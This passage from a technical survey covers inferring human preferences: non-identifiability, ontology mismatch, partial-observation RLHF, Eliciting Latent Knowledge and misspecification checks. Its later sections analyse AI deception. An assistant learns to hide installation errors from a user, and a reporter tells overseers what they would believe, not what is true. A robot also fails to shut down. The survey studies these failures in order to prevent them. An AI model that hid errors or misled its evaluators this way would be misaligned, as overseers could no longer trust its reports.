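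The theorem also depends on the choice of language, since someone could design one in which the true pair is the single symbol 0 and every other pair is extremely long. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude this by considering only languages in which a few basic operations are short, such as applying a planner to a reward function or reversing a sign. They concede that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. Still, a designer would have to know roughly what the true pair was to create a language that favoured it. Measuring simplicity differently doesn't seem to help. Counting a program's running time, for example, still favours the planner that ignores rewards, since it takes about as long to run as the policy alone.

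### The easy goal inference problem

Christiano described much the same difficulty even for an agent with unlimited computing power and a table that lists what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The "easy goal inference problem" is to use these to find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano considers this problem wide open.

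If the table shows someone burning their toast every morning, they may like it burnt or they may always forget about it. A helpful robot should burn the toast in the first case and take it out sooner in the second, but the entries in the table are the same in both. The table is also the best possible predictor of the person's behaviour, so choosing the model that predicts best, as designers normally do, only lets the robot imitate the person. To do better than the person, the robot needs to know which parts of their behaviour are mistakes, so Christiano regards the model of mistakes as the main part of the problem.

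Simple error models can be good enough in narrow domains, and Christiano gives driving from one place to another as an example. Google Maps has since provided strong evidence for this. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports that researchers inferred a reward function with 360 million parameters from 110 million trips, and used it to recommend routes 16–24% better on their measure of quality. Most drivers want to arrive soon and safely, and are fairly good at it. Christiano doubts that the approach would work for designing a city or running a company, where it is much less clear what a perfect decision would be. Progress in cognitive science might supply an answer, but Christiano thinks it is more likely to show that the question was badly defined.

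### Ambiguities that do less harm

Even a perfectly rational person's behaviour leaves more open than the scale of their utilities. A change known as shaping gives each state a number Φ, its potential, and adds

γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

to the reward for each step. Along any path, what one step adds for reaching a state, the next step takes away again. All plans from the same starting point therefore change in value by the same amount.

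The two reward functions in the example of the walk home differ in this way. Giving the park a potential of 100 adds 95 to the reward for stepping into it and subtracts 100 from the reward for stepping out. The difference caused trouble only because the agent had the wrong discount factor. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the general theorem that, in a fixed environment with a known discount factor, a person's behaviour determines their rewards for states and actions only up to shaping, however much data there is.

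The ambiguity is harmless only while the environment stays the same. Suppose a new gate lets the person cross the park in one step. One function still assigns the walk a value of 0. The other now assigns it 95, with no later loss of 100, so an agent using that function would send the person through the park every day instead of straight home.

The agent also can't separate what people believe from what they want by watching their behaviour. Suppose one person thinks there is a 10% chance of rain, would lose 10 units of utility by getting wet, and would lose 0.5 by carrying an umbrella on a dry day. Taking the umbrella avoids an expected loss of 0.1 × 10 = 1 and adds an expected loss of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so they take it. Another person thinks there is a 50% chance of rain, would lose 2 by getting wet, and would lose 0.9 by carrying an umbrella on a dry day. Their expected losses are the same,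 so they take it too. If all the second person's gains and losses are a fifth as large as the first's on wet days and 1.8 times as large on dry days, the two will even accept the same bets on the weather.

*Policy Alignment*, an essay by the researcher Abram Demski, calls this exchange of probability for utility Jeffrey-Bolker rotation, after Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker. The exchange affects a value learner because the learner combines the person's utilities with its own beliefs. If the robot puts the chance of rain at 30%, the umbrella has an expected benefit of 3 and an expected downside of 0.35 for the first person, so the robot packs it. For the second person the figures are 0.6 and 0.63, so the robot leaves the umbrella at home.

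Demski proposes that the robot do what the person would expect to be best, given the person's own beliefs and utilities. The robot then needs to learn only the products of the person's probabilities and utilities, which can be inferred from behaviour. A commenter objects that an AI that knew the winning lottery numbers should buy the ticket even if its owner would think this foolish. Demski replies that owners who trusted the AI's judgement of lottery tickets would approve of the purchase, and that owners who didn't would have good reason not to want it. But the proposal assumes that the person is rational. Demski acknowledges that an agent would still have to separate real beliefs from irrational ones, which brings back Armstrong and Mindermann's problem.

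Some wants cannot be learned from any evidence. Suppose someone wants the robot to leave out a drink for a ghost, which prefers either tea or coffee, and nothing observable depends on which. The robot's probability for each drink will stay at 1/2 forever. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, by Vanessa Kosoy, gives a formal version with two hypotheses that predict identical observations but call for opposite actions. Kosoy avoids such cases by letting rewards depend only on differences that some experiment could detect. For every such reward function, there is an experiment whose result gives the right reward on average.

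Because of this restriction, Kosoy's basic framework gives a robot's destruction the same reward whatever happens afterwards. But a robot bodyguard may have to step in front of a bullet, and whether that was worthwhile depends on events the robot will never observe.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) considers a person who judges an AI's behaviour from limited observations. Even an agent that knows exactly how this person forms beliefs about what they did not observe may find that several reward functions fit the person's feedback.

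### A rational person in many tasks

Most of these ambiguities disappear when the person is rational and the agent can vary the task. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) divides the person's reward into a part that stays the same in every task, such as a concern for safety or courtesy, and a part that is specific to the task and known to the agent.

Suppose a robot wants to learn how someone feels about a noisy room, on a scale from −1 to 1. The person can stay there or go to a quiet room worth 0. They leave, so the noisy room is worth less than 0 to them. The robot then adds a task reward of 0.5 for staying, and they stay, so the room is worth more than −0.5. When the robot lowers the reward to 0.25, they leave, so the room is worth less than −0.25. Each task halves the range, and after seven the robot knows the value to within 0.01. In Amin and colleagues'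 design, the robot can use the same seven tasks to measure every state at once, however many there are. Because the task reward has a known size, the robot also learns the scale of the person's utilities. It can't determine a constant added to the utility of every state, but that constant never affects a choice.

An agent that can't choose its tasks may never learn the whole reward function, but it can limit its mistakes. In this version, the person demonstrates the right behaviour whenever the agent's plan falls short by more than a set tolerance. With ten unknown numbers between −1 and 1 and a tolerance of 0.1, Amin and colleagues show that the agent makes at most about 1,065 such mistakes, however many tasks it faces. If the same task keeps coming up, the agent learns little about the reward function but can copy what the person did.

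The proofs require the person's demonstrations to be optimal. The task rewards could help even if they aren't, since someone who always did the opposite of what they wanted would leave more often when offered more to stay. But the agent could recognise that the person was acting against their own wants only by assuming that people want the offer.

### Assumptions that people supply

*How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?* argues that a prior over preferences is of little use without a rule connecting behaviour to preferences. CIRL usually assumes that people know their reward function and are noisily rational, which is false. A rule that people are biased and have an imperfect idea of their reward function is true but too vague for the agent to use. Making it precise would give the designer a joint prior over reward functions and policies, and writing that prior would take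 the same assumptions needed to escape Armstrong and Mindermann's result.

Armstrong and Mindermann call these assumptions normative because they concern what people ought to do given what they want. Observation alone can't supply them. Armstrong and Mindermann are hopeful because people constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and often agree. People could not agree this way unless they already shared some assumptions.

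With one assumption about how people choose, the robot can learn a lot about what they want. Suppose the designer tells it that people who are alone in the kitchen pour the drink they want four times in five. The robot still thinks the person is three times as likely to want tea as coffee, and then sees them pour three coffees. Each coffee multiplies the odds that they want coffee by 4, so three raise the odds from 1/3 to 64/3, or about 21 to 1. If the assumption is wrong, the robot will be just as confident, and its observations of people in kitchens won't reveal the error.

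The agent could ask people what they want. Their answers are useful evidence, but they are also behaviour, and Christiano's table already contains every answer the person would give to every question. Someone with a reversed planner would say the opposite of what they want. The agent therefore has to assume that people usually know what they want and mean what they say. This assumption seems a better starting point than a full list of human biases, although Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the order of the questions can change people's answers about their own values.

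They also consider looking inside the person's reasoning. Alice is playing poker against Bob, and only an unlikely pair of cards could beat her hand, but Bob is playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win money and think, based on the cards, that she probably will. Or she may be in love with Bob, want him to win, and think, based on his confidence, that he will. In this hand, the two reward functions are exact opposites. If Alice were a computer program, her code might show whether she was calculating from the cards or from Bob's manner. But the code would help only if a variable named "probability of winning" really represented that, and human brains don't have named variables.

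### Learning biases where the agent knows the reward

If the agent knows what someone wants in some tasks, it can see where their choices fall short and use that to infer what they want in other tasks. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this idea in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, using simulated people moving around small grids. Some were rational, while others were short-sighted, over- or underconfident, or gave in to nearby temptations. Half of the twelve types also made random mistakes. The researchers trained a neural network to learn how the simulated people planned, and worked backwards through it to find the reward function that best explained each person's behaviour. To test the inferred function, they measured how much of the possible reward an ideal planner would earn by pursuing it.

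| What the method assumed | Average share of the possible reward |
|---|---|
| The true rewards in 7,000 of 8,000 tasks | 89.5% |
| People are close to rational, with room for adjustment | 86.4% |
| People are noisily rational | 79.7% |
| People are perfectly rational | 67.0% |
| No starting point for the planner | 2.6% |

The last row shows Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem in practice. When the network learned the planner and the rewards together from an arbitrary start, it found almost worthless rewards but was the best at predicting what people would do. For a rational person in grids with the walls moved, it predicted 72% of moves correctly, compared with 64% for the version that started near rationality.

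Learning the planner had a drawback, because the neural network planned imprecisely. When the person was perfectly rational, Shah and colleagues recovered 98.1% of the reward with an exact planner and 86.9% with one learned from known rewards. But when the person was noisily rational, the exact planner recovered only 8.7%, against 91.4% for the learned one. They concluded that agents would need both built-in knowledge about biases and learning from data.

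Both successful methods also assume that people plan in the same way across similar tasks. In an interview with AXRP host Filan, Shah admitted he had no formal definition of "the same way". A planner could have a separate rule for every environment and still count as one planner. In practice, Shah and colleagues relied on a single neural network's tendency to learn simple rules.

Once the agent understands a person's biases, they can even help it learn what the person wants. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a driver who may or may not care about speed. A rational driver merges and stays in lane either way. A short-sighted driver who likes speed starts to overtake on the wrong side, which reveals the preference. In simulations with 64 possible reward functions, seven of the eight biases tested could make behaviour more informative than perfect rationality,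 if the agent had the right model and enough data. Treating a biased person as noisily rational could leave the agent worse off than ignoring the data and keeping its prior. Knowing the type of bias but not its exact strength was still better than assuming noisy rationality.

*Supervised Reward Inference* presents a newer method that leaves out the planner and trains a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour. It did at least as well as Shah and colleagues' method with known rewards for every type of simulated person in their test. In a harder test, a simulated robot arm had to pick up an object and put it in the right place, but the demonstrations only gestured towards the goal. The method closed 82% of the distance to the goal, compared with 90% for an arm trained on the true reward, while arms trained to imitate the gestures made no progress. On simpler tasks, it also learned from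 demonstrations that reached for the mirror image of the goal, which shows that even consistently backward behaviour is informative when the agent has known rewards to learn from.

The method needs many examples labeled with the correct rewards, and people must behave the same way when the method is used as they did in training. A simulator can supply the rewards for a robot arm, but for people, researchers would have to get them some other way. Chan and colleagues warn that if researchers infer the rewards from what people do or say, and are wrong about the biases involved, they will remain wrong without noticing.

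Filan suggests paying people in lottery tickets. If someone wants one ticket, two should be worth exactly twice as much to them, so the experimenter knows the rewards without asking. This relies on the independence axiom, which many people violate in choices like those in the Allais paradox. The method also gives known rewards only for small prizes, and people may take more care in choosing a career than in choosing between lottery tickets.

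## What if the agent and the person describe the world in different terms?

So far, the robot and the person have both divided the world into tea, coffee, kettles and cups, and the robot only had to learn which of these the person wanted. An ontology is the set of objects and concepts a model uses to describe the world, and a capable agent's ontology may well differ from that of the people it serves. The agent may predict best with molecules, or with learned quantities that have no name in any language. People will still want health, friendship and a tidy kitchen, so a more accurate world model can make their preferences harder to learn.

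### A useless remedy

Suppose someone believes that colds come from an imbalance of the humours, the four bodily fluids of ancient medicine, and that a herbal remedy restores the balance. They think taking the remedy raises their chance of being well tomorrow from 20% to 50%. Being well has a utility of 10 for them, and the remedy's price and bitter taste together subtract 1. To them, taking it is therefore worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4, and leaving it is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2. Given this difference of 2, they take the remedy for about four in five colds.

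The robot's world model contains viruses and immune cells but no humours, and the remedy does nothing in it. If the robot assumes that people plan with this model, it calculates that taking the remedy should be worth 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1 to the person, while not taking it should be worth 2. The robot can explain the person's behaviour only if it adds a value of 3 for the remedy itself, so it concludes that they enjoy the remedy.

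A pharmacist now offers a free, tasteless medicine that raises the chance of being well to 35% but can't be combined with the remedy. The robot values the medicine at 3.5 and the remedy at 1 + 3 = 4, so it brings the remedy, which is really worth only 1. The robot's figure of 4 matches the person's overestimate. A medical textbook could have corrected the person's belief, but it can't correct the robot's figure, because the robot has recorded the mistaken belief as a preference for the remedy itself.

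A robot that believed in humours would have understood this person better. It would also have brought the remedy, but it would have known what the remedy was for, so it could have switched to the medicine after reading the textbook.

Jessica Taylor considered designs in which the agent assumes that people plan in the agent's own ontology, and found them unpromising. Standard IRL works this way because it doesn't distinguish the two ontologies. Such an agent must either interpret a person's ignorance as a preference or use a human model complex enough to explain the ignorance. If the person only had a number wrong, such as believing 50% when the truth is 20%, a small addition to the human model would be enough. But someone who believes in humours will also avoid certain foods and take the remedy for low spirits. To predict all this, the human model has to include the humours, which means describing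 the person's ontology after all.

### Translating between ontologies

Alternatively, the agent could learn the person's ontology along with their utility function, using a prior over pairs of an ontology and a utility function defined on it. Taylor saw three ways to plan with the result. First, the agent could do what the person would do. Second, it could search for the plan that looks best in the person's ontology, which helps when the person can check a solution but can't find one, as with a logic puzzle. With either method, the agent would bring the remedy to someone who thought the medicine useless. Third, it could predict with its own world model and translate the results into the person's terms.

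To translate, the agent needs a map, φ. If ω is a history of the world in the agent's terms, φ(ω) is a probability distribution over the histories in the person's terms that might correspond to it. The agent's utility function is then

U_AI(ω) = E[U_H(φ(ω))],

where U_H is the person's utility function and the average is over those corresponding histories.

If the person only wants to be well, the map is fairly easy to draw, because the agent can tell from its own model when a cold is gone. It values the medicine at 3.5 and the remedy at 1. But suppose the person values balanced humours at 10 for their own sake. If the map counts the humours as balanced whenever the person feels well, the agent again values the medicine at 3.5 and the remedy at 1. If the map counts them as balanced whenever the person has taken the remedy, the remedy is worth 10 − 1 = 9 and the medicine 0. The agent can't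 use its knowledge of the body to decide which map is right, because the body contains no such balance.

Taylor was pessimistic about this design too, because the map would have to be extremely powerful and reliable. It would have to handle abstract concepts such as autonomy, translating a history in which the agent manipulates someone into one in which that person has little autonomy. A person's behaviour also doesn't fully determine their ontology, and any uncertainty about the ontology or the map makes the utility function uncertain. An agent that searches hard for high utility will tend to find whatever the map mistranslates as good, like the narrow spike that Cross and colleagues added to a utility function. The agent would also need a human model, and Taylor thought building one would amount to solving cognitive science. She concluded that none of her designs would do anything useful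 with superhuman intelligence.

Christiano objected that the core difficulty is the easy goal inference problem, not differences in ontology. He argued that a solution to that problem would have to explain people's mistakes, including those that come from a false picture of the world, so it would also deal with ontology. He did not see how progress on ontology would help explain the mistakes. Taylor mostly agreed, but thought a limited form of translation would be useful for concrete physical tasks, and saw no promising direct attack on the larger problem. Christiano took that as a reason to avoid any approach that needs one. He also doubted that people's knowledge is just a coarser description of the physical facts, since what someone knows about their dog does not seem to be stored as a summary of its atoms.

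His objection covers the person who takes the remedy to get well, because an agent that understood the person's mistake would bring the medicine. It doesn't cover the person who values the humours themselves, because an agent could know everything about that person's beliefs and wants and still not know what to do. *Clarifications/Variations*, a sequel to the essay *The Pointers Problem*, lists the difficulty of extracting human values from data separately from the difficulty of acting on values written in a foreign ontology.

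### A corridor with an extra cell

An agent can face the same difficulty with its own goal. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the hypothetical example of an agent that has to keep a room at a certain temperature, where its designers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, its goal no longer has a definite meaning in the model it uses to make predictions. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

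De Blanc proposed a way to build φ, the map from the new model to the old one, when both models have a finite number of states. The method also uses a map ψ from the old model to the new one. The map φ translates a state of the new model into the old model, the old model predicts the result of an action, and ψ translates that result back. The translated result should be as close as possible to the new model's own prediction. The same should hold in the other direction and for the predictions of what the agent would see. De Blanc measured the mismatches by Kullback-Leibler divergence, added them up, and used a program to search for the two maps with the smallest total.

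In the test case, an agent believes that it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. In the best of ten runs, the program matched the ends with the ends, the second new cell with the second old one, and the fourth new cell with the third old one. It split the middle cell almost evenly between the two old inner cells. The right end therefore keeps its utility of 1 and every other cell gets 0, as one would hope.

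If the goal had been to stand in the third of the four cells, the same map would give the fourth new cell a utility of 1 and the middle cell about 0.5. That may be a sensible compromise, but it doesn't follow from the original goal. Other changes of model offer no obvious compromise. If an agent built to maximise pleasure over time then learned about relativity, it would have to decide whose clock to use, and it might fly happy people around at nearly the speed of light or forbid them to move.

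De Blanc described the method as ad hoc and impractical for large models. It also assumes that both models have the same sensors and actions, which is natural when one agent revises its own model. A person and a robot have different senses and bodies, so a value learner would have fewer shared elements to use in matching one model to the other. De Blanc suggested studying how people reinterpret their own values when their picture of the world changes.

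### Wanting things that may not exist

John Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* explains why people's values are so hard to separate from their world models. Someone who cares about strangers wants them to be happy, even without ever hearing about it, so that person's utility function depends on the state of the world and not on an estimate of it. But the function's inputs, such as people, trees and happiness, are latent variables in the person's model, which the person infers and never observes directly. The utility function is likewise a latent variable in the agent's model. Some of the inputs may match nothing real. For example, a person may want ghosts to be happy, and would not be satisfied with merely thinking that they are.

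Suppose an AI shows someone pictures from several possible worlds and asks for a ranking. In one world a genocide is taking place in a remote country, but it usually doesn't appear in the pictures, so the person ranks that world as highly as the others. When a mass grave does appear in a news photograph, the person ranks that world low. The AI may conclude that the person wants mass killings kept out of the news. If the AI instead describes its possible actions, the person has to predict the consequences in limited time, using a model of the world that may be wrong. Some actions may not fit into that model at all, as genetic engineering would not have fitted into a medieval one.

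Wentworth argues that an AI will make bad predictions if it uses the person's world model, but that the variables the person's values depend on may not be defined in a better one. Steinhardt's warning about latent variables concerned errors in the AI's model, which designers can try to correct. Designers don't choose the person's model, so even a perfect AI would have to deal with that model's errors.

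The dilemma is less severe for some concepts than for others. Trees follow a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, so studying one tells an observer something about the next. Wentworth therefore expects even an alien with a very different world model could recognise the pattern. An agent can find no such pattern for ghosts. It could ask what the person would want if they learned that ghosts don't exist, but one person might drop the wish while another might transfer it to keeping up the graves. If so, the right translation depends partly on preference, and no general method of matching models will find it.

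### Learning how someone sees a maze

Researchers have tested the simpler case in which a person's model leaves out something that the agent's model includes. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) describes a walker who prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. Buildings surround the bakery. Some are unlocked, but the walker thinks of every building as an obstacle and so goes to the restaurant. An observer who overlooks this misunderstanding infers that the walker prefers the restaurant.

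The experiment used mazes with large blocks, some of which had notches that people could walk through. A simulated walker who ignored the notches could reach the preferred goal in only one of three mazes, and went to the other goal in the other two. Under the tea robot's 80% rule, an agent that assumes the walker knows about the notches gets odds of 4 to 1 for the wrong preference, because the walker visited the less-liked goal twice and the favourite once. The agent should also consider a walker who doesn't know about the notches. For that walker, two of the three choices are uninformative because only one goal was reachable. With equal priors on all four combinations of knowledge and preference, the probabilities of the three walks add up to 0.8 + 0.032 = 0.832 for the right preference and 0.2 + 0.128 = 0.328 for the wrong one, which gives odds of about 2.5 to 1 for the right preference.

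Rane and colleagues found the same pattern. In this case, standard IRL gave high probability to the wrong preference, while a version that inferred the walker's view of the maze together with the reward got the preference right. Of 100 people who watched the same walks, 70% inferred the right preference, compared with 98% or 99% in the three easier cases. Across the four cases, people's judgements correlated at 0.97 with the joint method and 0.76 with standard IRL, although four cases are very few for a correlation. Participants also had help, because the instructions told them that walkers might not be paying attention to the notches. The joint method had the same advantage, because the researchers built in the one feature that a walker might miss.

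They also give a limit on how much an agent can lose by ignoring the person's view of the task:

γ × (largest reward) / (1 − γ)² × (largest difference in predicted outcomes).

With γ = 0.9 and rewards of at most 1, an error of one percentage point about where an action leads gives a difference of 0.02 and a limit of 1.8. The best possible total is 10, so a small misunderstanding could cause a substantial loss. For someone who is completely wrong about one action, the limit is 180, which is uninformative because no two plans can differ by more than 20. In a later essay, *Concept Alignment* (2024), Rane and a partly different group argue more broadly that AI systems and people have to align their concepts before anyone can try to align their values.

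Having the person write a reward function does not always avoid this problem. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) prove in *Expectation Alignment* that sometimes no reward function will work. Suppose a robot can press one of two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe state, and the person has mixed up which is which. The person would approve only a reward function that favours the switch they think is safe, and that function would send the robot to the unsafe state.

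The example depends on rewards belonging to actions. In Mechergui and Sreedharan's model, the robot can no longer act once it reaches either end state, so a reward can only favour one switch over the other. If the person could reward arriving in the safe state, the same reward function would work in both models. Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that the robot should try to satisfy the expectations behind the reward function, because those carry over from the person's model to its own. But they assume that each of the robot's states corresponds to a known state in the person's model, and finding that correspondence is the difficulty with the believer in humours.

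### Judges who see only part of the work

People can also misjudge an agent whose concepts they share if they don't see everything it did. This matters for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of results, a system learns a reward function from the comparisons, and further training teaches the system to score well on it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what RLHF teaches when people see only part of what happened.

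In one of their examples, an assistant installs software while the user reads a log, and the assistant can suppress error messages. Suppose the installation works half the time. A success is worth 6, a failure with an error message is worth −4, and not trying is worth 0. A hidden failure is worth −5 because it takes longer to find. Showing errors is then worth 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 4 = 1, and suppressing them is worth 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 5 = 0.5. But suppose a user who sees an empty log thinks there is a 10% chance that the assistant hid a failure and a 90% chance that it never tried. To this user an empty log looks worth −0.5, so suppressing errors looks worth 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.75. Training on the user's comparisons therefore teaches the assistant to suppress errors. Showing errors looks better only to a user who, on seeing an empty log, puts the chance of a hidden failure above 80%.

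A suspicious user causes a different problem. If the user takes a lack of log entries to mean that the assistant is idle, the assistant learns to fill the log with details that the user would rather not read. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, and compare it to a student who spends a whole meeting with an adviser proving that last week's work got done. They call hiding the errors deceptive inflation. They proved that if the same events always look the same to the user, and the behaviour that looks best to the user is not the best behaviour, then that behaviour must involve overjustification, deceptive inflation or both.

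A learner that knows what the user believes can correct for some of this. It can treat the user's score for an empty log as a judgement on a mixture of hidden failure and no attempt. But a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so the user's comparisons reveal only an average of the two cases. The same data also fit a reward function that greatly overvalues success with errors suppressed and undervalues success without suppression. In four settings that Lang and colleagues simulated, ordinary RLHF never found the best behaviour. The version that took the user's beliefs into account found it in three, though they attribute one of these successes to luck. In the fourth, it still hid the errors. They also proved that when no such ambiguity remains, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values.

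All this assumes that people assign a probability to every possible sequence of events, which nobody does. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré suppose instead that people think in terms of features, and that the value of a sequence is the sum of its features, each multiplied by how much the person likes that feature. They cite a real case in which people judged videos of a simulated robot hand, and some thought the hand was holding a ball when it was only in front of the ball.

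Suppose a person watches videos of a hand and a ball, and likes two features, a firm grasp and smooth movement. They give 7 to a video they think shows both, and 2 to one they think shows only smooth movement. An agent that knows these beliefs can work out that a grasp is worth 5 and smooth movement 2. If the hand in the first video never touched the ball, the agent scores that behaviour 2 instead of 7, and learns to grasp. But if the person believes that every video shows either both features or neither, the agent learns only that the two together are worth 7.

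Designers don't know a person's list of features either. Lang and Forré prove that another list can replace it if a linear formula can translate the new features into the person's in a way that fits what the person believes about each video. The agent can then recover the person's values, provided that the new list leaves no ambiguity of the kind in the last example. For later experiments, they propose taking the features from a large pretrained AI model, partly because researchers already use linear methods to extract interpretable features from such models. In their theory, every history also has a true amount of each of the person's features. That is reasonable for a feature like "the hand grasped the ball", but not for one like "the humours were in balance", which has no true amount.

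### What is true and what a person would believe

The agent could tell people what happened instead of working out what they believe about its behaviour. Christiano had doubted that ontology was the core difficulty, but he later made it central to his work on this idea. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the AI predicts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions, and another part searches for actions that lead to footage people like. Some of these sequences protect the diamond, but others swap it for a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor must represent the tampering in some way to predict the footage.

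Christiano and colleagues add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People train it on cases simple enough that they know the answer. They hope it will become a direct translator, which converts what the predictor represents into human concepts. For example, if the predictor records what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and reports "in the vault", "in a robber's bag" or "out of the country". But the reporter might become a human simulator, which uses the predicted footage to predict what a person watching it would believe.

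The human simulator and the direct translator give the same answers whenever people are right, so correct training data can't distinguish them. If people label 1,000 cases and make five mistakes, the simulator matches all 1,000 labels and the translator matches only 995. Training then favours the simulator, which will report that the diamond is safe whenever the footage would fool a person. In *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center identified the map between the AI's model and a person's as the main difficulty.

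The center later held a prize competition for solutions. One suggestion was to reward reporters whose answers depend more on the predictor's internal state, because a human simulator can ignore most of it. The center's *ELK prize results* describes how a human simulator can still earn this reward. It can use the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that a person would consider possible after seeing the footage. Its answers then vary with the state without describing it.

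A discussion titled *implications of automated ontology identification* argues that if a thief recuts the diamond, whether it is still the same diamond may depend on why the owner wanted it, so the right translation depends partly on values. This raises the question of where a system would get the information about values if it could learn the translation from people's answers to a limited set of factual questions. One commenter first answered that the information would come from assuming that a true boundary between the cases exists.

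*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves theorems about which of the two reporters training can produce. The theorems apply to training methods that judge agents only by how well they do in training and have no preference among those that do equally well. If the evaluator is always right in training but would be wrong in some other situation, such a method may produce an agent that simulates the evaluator. For example, an engineer may correctly label every program in training as correct or faulty, and the agent may still learn to predict the engineer's verdict, including on programs whose faults the engineer would miss. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that follow a learnable pattern, every fully capable agent will simulate the evaluator. The theorems don't cover methods that look inside the agent or favour one kind of agent for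 another reason.

Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so their result shows that honest reports are hard to guarantee even when both share an ontology. They leave the case of different ontologies for later work, and ask what an honest answer would be if the question were about something with no counterpart in the agent's model.

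Experiments suggest that current language models represent some human concepts. *Split Personality Training* (2026) reviews work in which simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity recovered the correct answer even when the model's output was wrong. It also reviews work that found a consistent internal difference between true and false statements. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) adds evidence that models can estimate whether their own answers are right, and that larger models do this better. It proposes to use this knowledge by training a model on judgements from evaluators of varying quality, then asking it to answer as it would for an ideal evaluator.

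These models learned from human writing, so it isn't surprising that they distinguish true sentences from false ones. An agent that learned mainly from sensors might share fewer concepts with people. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth considers the extreme case where a faithful translation of human concepts would be too long to fit inside the AI, and concludes that full alignment with human values would then be impossible. The argument about trees gives some reason to expect that an agent would share our concepts of ordinary objects, since a concept like "tree" helps any agent predict a great deal. It is less clear how much a concept like autonomy helps with prediction. Taylor's map would have to translate that concept too, and experiments on true and false sentences don't test for it.

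## What can be done when the assumptions cannot be guaranteed?

Any of the assumptions can fail, and designers will rarely know in advance which. They can't find out from Bayes' rule, because it only compares the candidate utility functions with each other. To notice that all of them are wrong, an agent needs some further check.

### A trial period

Milli and colleagues proposed one such check for their robots, which had overridden good orders when a feature was missing. The robot obeys its first ten orders regardless. For each one, it also works out what it would have done if it had received only that order, using the weights that make the order most probable. The researchers proved that such a robot follows its first order whenever some set of weights makes that order the best action, so the choices of a robot with the right features should match nearly all ten orders. If they differ too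 often, the robot concludes that features are missing and keeps obeying. Otherwise it starts to use its own judgement. In simulations, this robot earned more reward than an unchecked one when features were missing, and as much when none were.

The robot that served tea in three sizes would soon fail the test, because no weight makes a medium cup the best. But the test gets weaker as the number of features grows. Suppose there are ten actions, as in these simulations. If the robot's model has one feature, only the actions with the highest and lowest values of that feature can be best, so an order that has nothing to do with the feature passes two times in ten. If the model has nine or more features with random values, every action is best for some set of weights, so every order passes, even if the person cares about none of those features. Following the advice to give a robot too many features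 rather than too few therefore makes the test less useful.

The test also depends on the robot choosing the weights that best explain the orders, without a prior. Milli and colleagues knew of no equally simple test for a robot that averages over a posterior, and took this as a reason to prefer the cruder method. Another advantage of the cruder method is that the robot acts the same way whatever level of noise the designer assumes in people's orders.

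Carey found a case in which the test fails. A person repeatedly orders the better of two actions, but a programming error makes the robot treat both as a single action. The robot predicts every order perfectly, passes the test, and then carries out the worse action forever. If the better action was to shut down, the robot will never shut down. Carey prefers a small, separate shutdown module that is simple enough for programmers to verify and works even if the prior and the reward function are wrong. The rest of the system would then need an incentive not to interfere with the module.

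### Room for something else

A Bayesian robot can check its hypotheses continuously if one of them stands for everything it hasn't thought of. Suppose the tea robot gives "always tea" and "always coffee" a prior of 49.5% each, and the remaining 1% to "something else", which predicts each drink as a coin toss. The person who wants tea in the morning and coffee in the evening again chooses 60 teas and 40 coffees. Without "something else", this record made the robot almost certain of "always tea". With it, "something else" becomes about 95 times as probable as "always tea", because a coin toss predicts the record much better than a tea drinker who slips one time in five.

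In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) built a hypothesis like this into a robot arm that learns when people push it. Suppose the arm is carrying a cup, and someone pushes the arm away from their body, which also happens to lower the cup. If the arm has a feature for height above the table but none for distance from people, the standard method infers that the person wants the cup lower.

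The new method first finds the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. It then estimates how well the person's push fits the known features as

k / (2 × (effort of the actual push − effort of the gentlest push)),

where k is 7 for an arm with seven joints and effort is the square of the force. Suppose a downward force of 3 would have lowered the cup by the same amount. If the person pushed down with a force of 3 and sideways with a force of 4, the efforts are 25 and 9, and the estimate is 7/32, or about 0.2. With a sideways force of only 1, it is 7/2 = 3.5. A low figure suggests that the person wanted something the arm has no feature for. The researchers collected pushes whose purpose they knew, and used them to turn the figure into a probability that a push concerns a known feature. The lower this probability, the less the arm changes its weights.

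Twelve people then corrected the arm in four tasks, using both the new method and the standard one. In two tasks the arm carried the cup too high, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. The arm had the relevant feature in one task of each pair but not the other. The new method kept the arm's path significantly closer to the right one when the arm lacked the feature (p = 0.001), but the two methods didn't differ significantly when it had the feature. Participants also reported less unwanted learning with the new method, though they didn't find that the arm completed the task better.

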